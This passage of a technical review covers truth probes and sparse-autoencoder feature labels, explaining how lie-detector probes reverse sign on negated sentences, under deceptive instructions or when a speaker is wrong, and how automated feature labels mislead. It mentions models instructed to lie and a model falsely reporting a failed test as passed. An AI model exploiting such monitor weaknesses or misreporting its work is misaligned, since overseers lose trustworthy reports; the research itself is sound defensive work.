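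Safety questions are often this unbalanced. In the post's example, the question is whether a proposed plan would be catastrophic for humanity, and the answer should almost always be "No". A researcher could balance the answers without knowing them by asking whether the plan is harmless for a random half of the plans. But the wording would then have the same effect as the extra word. A probe that combined wording and ending could classify every plan as harmless and be wrong only about the catastrophic ones. Cluster normalization wouldn't solve this, because it would probably separate the two wordings and make the answers unbalanced again within each cluster.

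### Could more logic single out truth?

CCS uses only one rule of logic, that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Truth follows many other rules, and a method that enforced them might exclude features that satisfy the negation rule but don't represent truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to work against simple distractors such as the extra word. Whether a sentence ends in "Banana" doesn't follow the rules for "and" and "or", so a method that enforced those rules should exclude it.

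They doubt that it would rule out other agents' beliefs, because powerful models can simulate those beliefs, which may be as consistent as the truth. For example, three unrelated statements can be true or false in eight combinations, and each combination gives a truth value to every statement built from them with "and", "or" and "not", without contradiction. Logic excludes incoherent answers but still leaves 2ⁿ coherent ones for n unrelated statements.

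Another reply, which Farquhar and colleagues attribute to Burns, is that a network represents only a few features that behave like truth, so a researcher could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing the views of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

The evidence on how many such features exist is mixed. Running CCS repeatedly on UnifiedQA, with each new direction orthogonal to the earlier ones, produced 20 directions of similar accuracy. Removing the first lowered accuracy only from 92% to 91%, which suggests there are many such features. But removing just the difference between the average true and average false activations lowered the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50%. The 20 directions may therefore contain overlapping parts of the same information,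 and orthogonal probes can also give the same answers. To show that two directions represent different viewpoints, a researcher needs questions on which the viewpoints disagree.

### Why a truth direction can reverse on negated sentences

Even a direction that follows truth may not have the same sign everywhere. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this with two directions instead of one. They approximate the activation of a statement as

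a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P.

Here μ is the average activation for the statement's dataset, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The *general truth direction* t_G always points from false to true. The *polarity-sensitive direction* t_P does so only when the statements are affirmative, and with negated statements it points the opposite way.

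A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't distinguish the two directions and learns their sum, t_G + t_P. Suppose that t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2), so that the sum is (1, 2), and leave out μ:

| Statement | True? | Activation | Score along t_G + t_P | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun is a star | yes | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| The Sun is a planet | no | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
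| The Sun is not a planet | yes | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| The Sun is not a star | no | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The affirmative direction ranks the two affirmative sentences correctly (AUROC 1) and the two negated sentences in reverse order (AUROC 0). Pooling all four gives an AUROC of 0.75, which makes the probe look mediocre and hides the reversal on negated sentences.

In general, this direction gives a true negated statement the score

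(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

The probe works on negated statements if t_G is longer than t_P, performs at chance if t_G and t_P are equally long, and swaps true and false if t_P is longer.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from labeled statements on all but one topic and tested them on the remaining one. On LLaMA3-8B, t_G classified both affirmative and negated statements well, while t_P was accurate on affirmative statements but had near-zero accuracy on negated ones. t_G also worked on sentences with "and" and "or", which they hadn't used in training. True and false number comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", have no polarity in this sense and separated only along t_G.

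The AUROC of Vicidomini's axis for Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 0.981 on affirmative facts to 0.079 on negated ones, a nearly complete reversal. The general direction scored 0.954 on the negated facts. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415, so they point in partly opposite directions. If these two directions are equally long, t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G.

### Mixing affirmative and negated statements

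Adding negated statements to the training data seems like an obvious solution, but for an unsupervised method it can make things worse. In the example above, the true-minus-false differences are (2, 4) for the affirmative pair and (2, −4) for the negated one. The sum of the products ddᵀ is

[4 8; 8 16] + [4 −8; −8 16] = [8 0; 0 32],

and its principal direction is (0, 1), which is t_P. The method returns the one direction that has no consistent sign.

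Vicidomini observed this on real activations. When he mixed both kinds of pairs, the leading direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. He presents this as a success because the method recovered the polarity-sensitive direction without polarity labels, but it would be a failure for someone who wanted a truth probe. Mixed anchors would reveal the failure, since about half would indicate each sign. Affirmative anchors alone would not, because they would all indicate the same sign.

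Fitting the two kinds of statements separately raises another sign problem. Each fit gives a line with an arbitrary sign. Adding the two directions gives t_G if their signs match and t_P if they don't. The word "not" can settle this without labels. If exactly one of "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" is true, then

[h(star) − h(planet)] + [h(not planet) − h(not star)] = ±4 t_G.

Both brackets subtract a false statement from a true one, or both do the reverse, so t_P cancels in either case. One unknown sign remains, and anchors can determine it.

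### The reversal depends on the layer

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* examined every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on new sentences of this kind from layer 4 on. On sentences with "not", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, but this problem disappeared in the middle layers.

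The two directions explain the change. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and after that t_G's share became the larger one as t_P's shrank. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12 in LLaMA3-8B, where the affirmative direction failed to separate true from false negated statements, rather than separating them in reverse. This fits the formula, which predicts chance performance when the two directions are equally long. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* concludes that the two-dimensional picture reflects a stage of the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth.

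Accuracy on the training distribution does not show whether a direction keeps its meaning on other inputs. A researcher who picks the earliest layer with near-perfect accuracy on affirmative sentences would pick one where the direction classifies negated sentences backwards.

Harder tasks cause a different failure, in which the probe loses the signal rather than reversing it, so changing the sign wouldn't help. A probe trained to check whether exactly two of two listed cities are in a given country scored only 0.57 when the list had five cities, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82.

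### Context and instructions

The text before a statement also affects its score. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how much a probe's output for a statement changes when another sentence precedes it. Some change is appropriate. "The children are wet" becomes more likely after "Four children are playing in some water". An unrelated sentence or a string of random characters should have no effect, so they compared the two kinds of change:

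error = |p(after irrelevant text) − p(alone)| / |p(after relevant premise) − p(alone)|.

If the relevant premise raises the output from 0.5 to 0.7 and an unrelated one raises it to 0.65, the error is 0.75.

On science questions with Llama2-7b, a logistic regression probe trained without premises had 93% accuracy, but random characters moved its output about as much as relevant premises did (an error of 1.04), and unrelated premises moved it almost as much (0.90). Training with relevant premises reduced these errors to 0.52 and 0.58. The errors are ratios, so they can exaggerate the problem when the relevant premise has little effect. They also don't show how often an irrelevant sentence pushed a statement across the cutoff. Still, the results show that a probe tested only on isolated sentences may behave differently in a conversation.

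Adding an instruction to the prompt can change the direction a probe learns. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compared plain statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the directions learned in the two settings were almost orthogonal in some layers, and probes trained on plain statements did much worse on the prompted ones in certain layers. Instructions also improved transfer between tasks, as probes trained on two-step arithmetic scored 0.96 on simple facts when the prompts for both included such an instruction, but transferred only weakly without one.

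Instructions to lie are the most important case for safety. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to judge statements truthfully, deceptively, or without further guidance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged 97% of affirmative statements correctly under the truthful instruction and 10% under the deceptive one. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell from 98% to 16%. Mistral-7B mostly did not follow the deceptive instruction, and its accuracy fell only from 96% to 92%.

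Using sparse autoencoders, Long and colleagues found that, compared with no guidance, the deceptive instruction changed the pattern of active features far more than the truthful one did. In Llama, the change on statements about cities was sharpest around layers 10 to 15. Some features switched consistently between the truthful and deceptive conditions, and the researchers suggest using them to detect deception. That use would require a further check, because the deceptive prompt contains words like "dishonest" and "incorrectly". A feature that responds to those words would also switch, and it might not detect a model that lies without being instructed to.

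They trained linear probes to predict the model's answer, "True" or "False", and the probes could do so under all three instructions. But if a model always lies, a probe that predicts its answers perfectly has an AUROC of 0 for truth. Since they trained separate probes for each instruction, their results don't show whether a truth probe fitted under honest instructions would keep its sign under deceptive ones.

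### A test grid

These failures suggest varying polarity, topic, speaker, instruction and layer. The researcher uses the anchors to fix the direction and its sign, then reports a separate AUROC for every combination. Two polarities, five topics, three speaker conditions (no speaker, a speaker who is right and a speaker who is wrong) and three instructions give 90 AUROCs per layer.

An average can hide the cells that matter most. Here are invented results for a probe that follows the speaker's opinion whenever there is one:

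| | No speaker | Speaker is right | Speaker is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Negated | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.11 |

If 45% of the data has no speaker, 50% has a speaker who is right and 5% has a speaker who is wrong, the average over the cells is about 0.92. The probe would look good even though it fails when the speaker is wrong, which is when someone would want a lie detector.

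The direction has to keep the same sign in every cell of the grid. Choosing the better sign for each cell would turn an AUROC of 0.08 into 0.92 and hide the reversal. It also helps to compute each cell's AUROC for rival labels, such as the speaker's opinion or the model's answer. AUROC depends only on the order of scores within a cell, so it can't show that all the scores in one cell are higher than in another. Such a shift would affect a monitor with a single cutoff, so the researcher should also report accuracy at that cutoff.

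Small cells produce false alarms. With n true and n false statements, the AUROC of a probe that guesses has a standard deviation of

√((2n + 1) / (12n²)),

or about 0.09 for n = 20. Among 90 such cells, four or five would fall outside the range from 0.32 to 0.68 by luck. Counting a cell as reversed only below 0.2 reduces the chance of even one false reversal to about 5%. Milder reversals need larger cells. The researcher should also choose the layer using both affirmative and negated statements, and then test it on cells that played no part in the choice.

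How to handle a reversed cell depends on whether the user can recognize it. The word "not" is visible in the text, so a monitor could use a different sign for negated sentences, or the general direction for all of them. But nobody can tell from the text alone that a speaker is wrong, which is what the probe was supposed to find out. If the reversed cells can't be recognized from the text, the direction shouldn't be labeled "true", even if the label fits every other cell.

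## Writing and testing labels for sparse autoencoder features

A test grid suits a single direction that a researcher already has a name for. An SAE produces far too many unnamed features to label by hand, so researchers have a language model write the labels and usually have one grade them too.

### How the pipeline works

The standard pipeline has four steps:

1. Run the network and the SAE on a large body of text, and record how strongly each feature is active on each token.
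2. Show excerpts that activate a feature to a language model, the *explainer*, which writes a short label.
3. Give the label and new excerpts, without the activations, to a second model, the *scorer*, which predicts where the feature is active.
4. Compare the predictions with the recorded activations.

EleutherAI released open-source software for writing and testing feature labels in July 2024. The software puts brackets around the active tokens in each excerpt. In one example, the brackets enclose "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so a sensible label would be "idioms". Processing 1.5 million features of GPT-2, an early language model, would have cost about $1,300 with this software, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

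There are three common ways to score a label. In *simulation*, the scorer guesses the feature's strength on every token. If a is the true strength and g the guess, the score is the Pearson correlation over all tokens,

r = Σ(a − ā)(g − ḡ) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(g − ḡ)²),

where ā and ḡ are the averages. In *detection*, the scorer reads whole excerpts and answers yes or no to whether the feature is active anywhere in them. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each excerpt carry marks, and the scorer answers whether the marked tokens are the ones the label describes.

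Detection and fuzzing use *balanced accuracy*,

½ (share of positive cases accepted + share of negative cases rejected).

Balanced accuracy matters because active and inactive excerpts are rarely equally common. EleutherAI tested detection with 50 active and 20 inactive excerpts per feature, so a scorer that always answered "yes" would be right 71% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

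### One feature, four labels

Take a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", which is EleutherAI's example of a feature that is easy to mislabel. Suppose that we test it on four sentences and count each word as one token:

- "Please don't stop now" (strength 8 on "stop")
- "It won't stop raining" (strength 6 on "stop")
- "Meet at the stop" (inactive)
- "Cats sleep all day" (inactive)

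For simulation, the scorer guesses 1 on each word that fits the label and 0 elsewhere. For fuzzing, we use the first two sentences twice, once with "stop" marked and once with a wrong word marked ("don't" in the first and "raining" in the second). A scorer that follows each label exactly would produce these scores:

| Label | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
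| the word "stop" | 0.78 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| negation words | −0.14 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

"Negation words" gets a perfect detection score because negations occur in exactly the sentences that activate the feature. Only the other two scores show that the label names the wrong word. "The word 'stop'" gets a perfect fuzzing score because every "stop" in the two active sentences activates the feature.

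The second label's other scores depend entirely on "Meet at the stop". If we replace that sentence with "Meet at the bridge", the label scores 0.99, 1.00 and 1.00, the same as the correct label. EleutherAI warns of this problem. All three methods reward *recall*, the share of the feature's activity that a label covers. Random inactive text is a weak test of *precision*, the share of what the label covers that activates the feature.

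Scores on real features are much lower than in this example. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) labeled features related to pornography, politics, violence and terror in Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. Their average simulation score was 0.33 with DeepSeek-R1 as the explainer, 0.29 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.19 with QwQ-32B. They consider labels that score above 0.2 interpretable, although a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation in a feature's activity.

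### What activates a feature and what it promotes

A label can describe the text that activates a feature or the output that the feature makes more likely. To find the second, researchers compare the feature's direction d with the vector uₜ that the network uses to score each possible next token t. The product

uₜ · d

is positive for tokens that the feature promotes and negative for those it suppresses. This covers only the direct effect on the output and leaves out anything that later layers do with the feature.

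A label based on the tokens that activate a feature can be very different from one based on the tokens the feature promotes. EleutherAI describes a feature in Pythia, a small open model, that activates on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks. These active tokens alone gave the explainer little to base a label on. But the tokens the feature promotes most are "her", "she" and "herself", which suggests the label "promotes female pronouns".

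Simulation, detection and fuzzing all test labels that describe which text activates a feature. A scorer who reads "promotes female pronouns" would look for passages about women and do badly, even if the label is right. To test that label, the scorer would have to predict what the model writes next. A low score can therefore mean that the researcher used the wrong test for a good label.

A newer method describes a whole activation in words instead of labeling features one by one. In a *natural language autoencoder*, one language model turns an activation into a short text, and another rebuilds the activation from that text alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report that the rebuilt activations preserved 60–80% of the variance on several Claude models. The training objective doesn't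 require the text to be true, and they found that it often contains invented details. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the text only has to identify an activation, not explain what it does. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first shows why a model would think of Texas when asked about Dallas. An experiment posted as *how robust are natural language autoencoders* supports the objection. On Qwen2.5-7B, an autoencoder that started from deliberately false descriptions preserved 68% of the variance, against 70% after a normal start, although 99.3% of its claims about the input text were implausible. About 92% of the normal version's claims were also implausible.

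### How a good feature gets a bad label

The explainer may have been given only the strongest examples. In the toy case, the feature is more active after "don't" than after "won't", so an explainer given only the top excerpts would produce the label "'stop' after 'don't'". EleutherAI found that labels based on top examples were too narrow, and that those based on examples from the whole range of strengths performed better on weakly activating text. Giving the explainer more information, such as the promoted tokens, did not significantly improve scores, and prompting it to reason step by step made the labels vaguer.

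Labels that are too broad are harder to catch. Suppose one in 500 random excerpts contains "stop" without a negation before it. A set of 20 random inactive excerpts then has only a 4% chance of including one that would show that the label "the word 'stop'" is too broad.

For safety, the most serious error is confusing text about a behavior with the behavior itself. These two labels for a feature make different predictions:

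| Situation | "Discusses deception" | "Is deceiving" |
|---|---|---|
| The model accurately summarizes a novel about a con artist | active | inactive |
| The model reports that a failed test passed, without mentioning lies | inactive | active |
| The model plays a con artist and lies to a customer | active | active |
| The model answers a question about the weather honestly | inactive | inactive |

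Only the first two rows can distinguish between the labels. Pipelines usually take their excerpts from web text, which contains many passages about deception. But a model processing such a passage isn't deceiving anyone, so web text provides no examples of the second row. A high detection score on this text supports at most the label "discusses deception".

The way researchers select features can cause the same confusion. Weng and colleagues took queries about a risky topic, had a language model rewrite each one without the topic, and kept the features that responded mainly to the originals. This is a good way to find features that track a query's topic, but it doesn't show whether those features also track what the model is about to do, such as refusing or helping.

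The same problem affects labels such as "reasoning". Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work that inserts typical cue words into other text and rewords passages without changing their meaning. If a "reasoning" feature responds to words like "therefore" wherever they occur, its label should mention those words.

### Features that skip some of their cases

In *feature absorption*, a feature seems to track a concept but stays inactive on some cases, where a more specialized feature fires instead. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of features in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. One fires on words that start with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state". The other fires only on "state".

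An SAE's training objective can produce such gaps. Suppose that the activation for "state" contains a direction p for "starts with 'sta'" and a perpendicular direction q for the meaning of the word, each with length 1. Two features could represent them with a strength of 1 each, for a total activity of 2. A single feature pointing along (p + q)/√2 reconstructs the same activation with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Training penalizes activity, so it favors the single feature, and the "sta" feature can stay at zero. Someone who looks only at the "sta" feature would then wrongly conclude that the activation doesn't contain information about the first letters.

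Ordinary scoring is unlikely to reveal that the "sta" feature doesn't fire on "state". The active excerpts come from places where the feature fires, so they don't test it on "state", and random inactive excerpts may not contain the word either. The label "words starting with 'sta'" can therefore get an excellent score. One expert in the study by Kim and colleagues noticed the problem only by reading examples for both features side by side.

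### What a good score shows

A high score is evidence for a label only if it could not have been reached without the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested this on fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers browse SAE features and their labels. On 500 features from GPT-2, the stored language-model scorers had a balanced accuracy of 0.838, while a simple rule that counted marks without using the label reached 0.969.

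The rule works because of how the software places the marks. In an active excerpt, the software marks every token with at least 30% of the excerpt's maximum strength. An inactive excerpt has no active tokens, so the software marks n random tokens, where n is the average number of active tokens in the active excerpts, rounded up. But weakly active tokens count toward n without being marked. If an active excerpt has three active tokens with strengths 10, 2 and 1, it gets one mark but counts as three in the average. Inactive excerpts ended up with 3.6 marks on average and active ones with 1.9. The rule answers "no" if an excerpt has exactly n marks and "yes" otherwise.

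Chen supplied the rule with the value of n, which a scorer wouldn't normally know. A second rule doesn't need n. It returns "yes" for every excerpt with fewer marks than the most heavily marked one in the set. In a preregistered test on 500 other GPT-2 features, this second rule scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On a much smaller sample from a Gemma model, the difference was too uncertain to show which did better.

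The amount that such rules can achieve has an exact limit. Let P₊ and P₋ be the distributions of the marks on active and inactive excerpts. The best rule that reads only the marks has a balanced accuracy of

½ (1 + TV(P₊, P₋)),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If 60% of active excerpts have one mark, the other 40% have two, and all inactive excerpts have two, TV is 0.6 and the limit is 0.8. Drawing both sets of marks from the same distribution brings the limit down to 0.5, which is chance.

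Simulation data can contain similar clues. Neuronpedia cuts most of its GPT-2 excerpts so that the strongest token is in the middle. Guessing 1 for the middle token and 0 for all others gave an average correlation of 0.73. In test data that OpenAI released for GPT-2 XL, some excerpts are highly active and others are random. A calculation that used only each excerpt's true average strength scored 0.29 on this data, while GPT-4 with the labels scored 0.16. A correlation can therefore come from distinguishing active excerpts from inactive ones, without identifying the right tokens.

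Chen proposes a test with two conditions. Let S be the best score of any rule, from a family chosen in advance, that ignores the label. A score counts as evidence for the label only if

score(real label) > S and score(shuffled label) ≤ S,

where the shuffled label belongs to another feature. If the scorer does equally well with another feature's label, its success must come from something else.

To show that a scorer can pass, Chen cut new excerpts at random positions, which reduced the middle-token rule's score to about zero. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, then scored 0.33 with the real labels and 0.01 with shuffled ones. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.19 and 0.02, respectively.

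The language models may not have used this shortcut. When Chen matched the marks in active and inactive excerpts, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499, but Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.001 from 0.861. This suggests that the model was judging the marked words rather than counting marks. The original items couldn't show this because a rule that ignored the label did even better on them.

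Chen also stresses that the results don't show published rankings of features or dictionaries to be wrong. Across 49 features, Jev's scores on the stored excerpts had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on the new ones, compared with a correlation of 0.51 with the middle-token rule. This is weak reassurance, because when Chen checked the test by planting a position clue in half of the features, the test didn't detect the effect in any of 200 attempts.

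### Random dictionaries with good labels

Another way to check a score is to apply it to an SAE that has had little chance to learn anything meaningful. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs in which part of the network kept random values. They tried three versions:

- The *frozen decoder* keeps its feature directions at random values throughout training.
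- The *soft-frozen decoder* can adjust each direction, but the direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- The *frozen encoder* keeps random weights for deciding when each feature fires and learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

On activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, these baselines scored close to normally trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on predicting known concepts from individual features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits to the model's knowledge.

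The soft-frozen baseline is less random than its name suggests, because a unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of length 0.6 in a learned direction. But interpretability scores also stayed high for the other baselines. A random direction can respond to recognizable kinds of text because the activations are organized, and an explainer can then describe that text correctly. The score measures how well the label fits the unit, not whether training discovered a unit the network uses.

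The same researchers built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four SAE designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth recovered 43%. Lamsiyah and colleagues also cite a study by Heap and colleagues in which, in several settings, SAEs trained on networks with random weights had interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on real networks.

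### One label for many features

A label can also describe a feature correctly without distinguishing it from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalyzed 722 features that researchers had labeled by hand in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features.

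Information theory gives a measure of what the labels leave open. If nₐ of N features have label a, then someone who knows a feature's label still lacks, on average,

Σ (nₐ/N) log₂ nₐ

bits of information about which feature it is. With four features labeled "plural nouns", "plural nouns", "he" and "she", this comes to half a bit. In McCann's data it was 2.85 of the 9.50 bits needed to identify a feature, as much uncertainty as choosing among about seven equally likely features.

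These numbers probably overstate the problem for a typical dictionary, because the features came from a study that concentrated on a few grammatical topics. Many of the features that share a label are also in different layers, and a network may well represent the same concept in more than one layer. Shared labels are harmless if someone only wants to know what kind of text activates a feature, but they are a problem for a researcher who has to choose one of the 101 features for a probe, because the notes on those features show real differences. Some "plural nouns" features fired mainly in algebra or scientific text, and others predicted verb forms such as "are" and "were".

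McCann proposes a *discrimination score* to detect this. For a feature f, the researcher picks several neighbors, which are features with similar activity. For each neighbor g, the scorer compares a text on which only f fires with a text on which only g fires, and judges which one f's label fits better. The score is the share of comparisons in which the scorer chooses f's text, so a label that fits both features equally well gets about 0.5. McCann hasn't yet tested the score with a language model. With eight neighbors and four pairs of texts for each, it would take roughly 32 times as much compute as a detection score.

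### Labels across languages and scripts

A label such as "diseases and conditions" implies that the feature responds to diseases in any language the model can read. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Fixed rules convert one alphabet into the other, so the script can change while the wording stays the same.

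The test used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, with paraphrases that native speakers had checked. For each sentence, Karne selected features of Gemma-3-27B that were active at the last token of both the English original and a Russian paraphrase, and whose Neuronpedia labels described content. The *miss rate* is how often such a feature was inactive on another version of the same sentence:

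| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, features failed to fire on Serbian about four times as often as on reworded English, and on Cyrillic Serbian 1.35 times as often as on Latin-script Serbian. For example, a feature labeled "Olympic athletes" fired on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence about a visually impaired skier, but not on the Cyrillic Serbian version.

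The comparison with English is somewhat biased against Serbian, because Karne selected features that already fired on the English and Russian versions. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, so it is stronger evidence. The miss rates also count only the last token, and a more general feature may have fired in place of the missing one. The rates were nearly the same without the requirement that labels describe content, so the gap is a property of the features that the labels leave out.

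Karne suggests that the pattern follows how common each language and script is in the training data. Whatever the cause, someone using a "violent content" feature to screen conversations would need to measure its miss rate in every language those conversations use, because the label doesn't show that the rate varies by language.

### Better tests and human review

The simplest improvement is to replace random inactive excerpts with *hard negatives*, which resemble the active ones but don't activate the feature. For the toy feature, these would be sentences with "bus stop" or "stop talking". EleutherAI suggests finding them automatically by taking excerpts that activate features with similar directions but not the original feature. To detect absorption, a researcher can search for excerpts that fit the label and check whether the feature activates on them.

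The explainer can use failed predictions to improve the label, which Lamsiyah and colleagues call counterexample-guided revision. For example, the first label might be "the word 'stop'". If the feature doesn't activate on "Meet at the stop", the explainer changes the label to "'stop' as a verb". If the feature doesn't activate on "Stop talking" either, the next label is "'stop' after a negation". The researcher then has to test the final label on new sentences, such as "You can't stop here", because the explainer has already seen the old ones.

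Comparing labels from several explainers is another common check. Kim and colleagues measured how much labels from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite overlapped. When each model gives one phrase, the consensus is 1 if all three phrases mean the same and 1/3 if only two do. But explainers that see similar examples can make the same mistake. In Karne's study, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite both gave the label "diseases and conditions" to a feature that did not activate on a sentence about infectious diseases in Latin-script Serbian.

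Kim and colleagues therefore built DECODE to bring people back into the process. It shows a researcher the excerpts that activate each feature, along with the three labels and their scores. The researcher then sorts the feature into one of five categories. "Well-explained" means that the labels fit. "Missed syntax" and "missed context" mean that the labels leave out a pattern, such as a shared word ending or a shared topic. "Noisy activation" means that the excerpts have no clear pattern, and "incoherent splitting" covers arbitrary divisions like the one between "sta" and "state". A classifier trained on these decisions sorts the remaining features.

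Three experts each spent about two hours on 16,384 features from Gemma-2-9B. Each made between 138 and 168 decisions by hand, and the classifier sorted the rest. In the results, 45–51% of features counted as well-explained and about 43–46% as noisy. If this is roughly right, rewriting labels wouldn't help with most of the features that weren't well-explained, because they have no clear meaning.

One of the researchers, with help from a language model, then carefully sorted 233 features for comparison. The measure was *macro-F1*, which combines precision and recall into a score for each category and averages those scores, so rare categories count as much as common ones. Sorting by automatic scores alone reached 0.36. Individual experts reached 0.37 to 0.41, pairs 0.50 to 0.54, and all three together 0.62.

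Individual experts did only slightly better than the automatic scores, but the two made very different errors. The automatic scores identified only 10% of the noisy features and classified 58% of them as well-explained, while the experts identified 67–87%. The experts, however, recognized fewer of the well-explained features and found only 23–44% of the incoherent splits, compared with 77% for the automatic scores.

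The classifier's decisions on the experts' behalf scored only 0.23 to 0.29, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for decisions the experts made by hand. The whole group's score of 0.62 also doesn't apply to the full dictionary, because at least one expert had sorted each of the 233 features by hand. The comparison set consisted largely of difficult features, so the classifier may do better on the rest, but these results don't justify trusting its decision on any particular feature.

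The order of the evidence also seems to affect people's decisions. One expert read the explainers' common phrases before the excerpts and later reversed three decisions, while the two who read the excerpts first did not show this pattern. Kim and colleagues recommend forming a guess from the excerpts before reading any labels.

### Grades of evidence

Lamsiyah and colleagues propose a scale for judging how well the evidence supports a claim about a feature. Selected activating examples alone are weak evidence for a label. The evidence is moderate if the label predicts where the feature is active and inactive in new text. It is stronger if the label also holds up against hard negatives and counterexamples and distinguishes the feature from similar ones. By this standard, a good detection score with random inactive excerpts is moderate evidence at best, and weaker if a rule that ignores the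 label does equally well.

A feature can have an excellent label for the text that activates it but only weak support as a lie detector, because using a feature to predict or diagnose something, as a safety monitor does, requires separate evidence. A correlation on the data used to choose the feature is weak evidence that it predicts well. Good predictions on new data, compared with a sensible baseline, are moderate evidence. Stronger evidence requires testing the feature on other kinds of data, checking that the predicted probabilities are accurate, and looking for confounding properties and leaked answers.

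The scale requires more evidence for claims about what a feature does inside the network. Finding that features are active at the same time is only weak evidence of a causal role. Moderate evidence requires an intervention that changes the model's behavior as the researcher predicted. Stronger evidence also requires ruling out that the change came from errors in the SAE's reconstruction or from a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

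## Using interventions to test a label and its sign

A label can predict exactly where a feature is active and still be wrong about what the feature does. Researchers test what it does by changing the feature while the network is running and observing the output. These interventions can also determine the sign of a direction without labeled examples. If adding a direction to the activations makes a model more likely to answer "true" when asked about "The Sun is a planet", that end of the direction pushes toward "true". The outside information used here is the meaning of the word "true". The sign therefore describes the model's answer, which isn't the truth if the model is mistaken or lying.

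### How to run the test

The test is most informative if the researcher writes down the prediction first:

1. Use the label to predict which outputs should rise or fall when the feature increases, and which should stay the same.
2. Increase the feature by adding a multiple of its direction (steering), or remove its contribution (ablation).
3. Compare the change in the output with the prediction.
4. Repeat the edit at the same layer with random directions of the same length.

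The random directions are necessary because any large enough change disturbs a network.

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, ran a test of this kind on mathematical solutions whose only error is a minus written instead of a plus, or the reverse. In each of five open models, they found late layers that influence this choice and a direction along which those layers push toward a minus. Subtracting the direction in Llama-3.3-70B changed 21 of 26 wrong minuses in calculus problems. Random directions of the same size changed 1 of 923 cases across all five models.

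To test whether the direction represents making an error, Agarwal and colleagues made the same edit where Llama had written the correct symbol in another task, computing determinants. The edit changed 131 of 138 correct minuses and none of 72 correct pluses, so the direction represents "write a minus", whether or not a minus is correct.

### Keeping the reconstruction error out of the result

Editing an SAE feature needs some care, because an SAE never rebuilds an activation exactly. Let z be the list of feature strengths and D the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. The part of the activation h that the SAE misses is

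e = h − (b + Dz).

The obvious way to remove a feature is to set its strength to zero, which gives a new list z′, and continue the network from b + Dz′. But this also deletes e, so the output changes for two reasons at once. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that adds the error back:

h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z).

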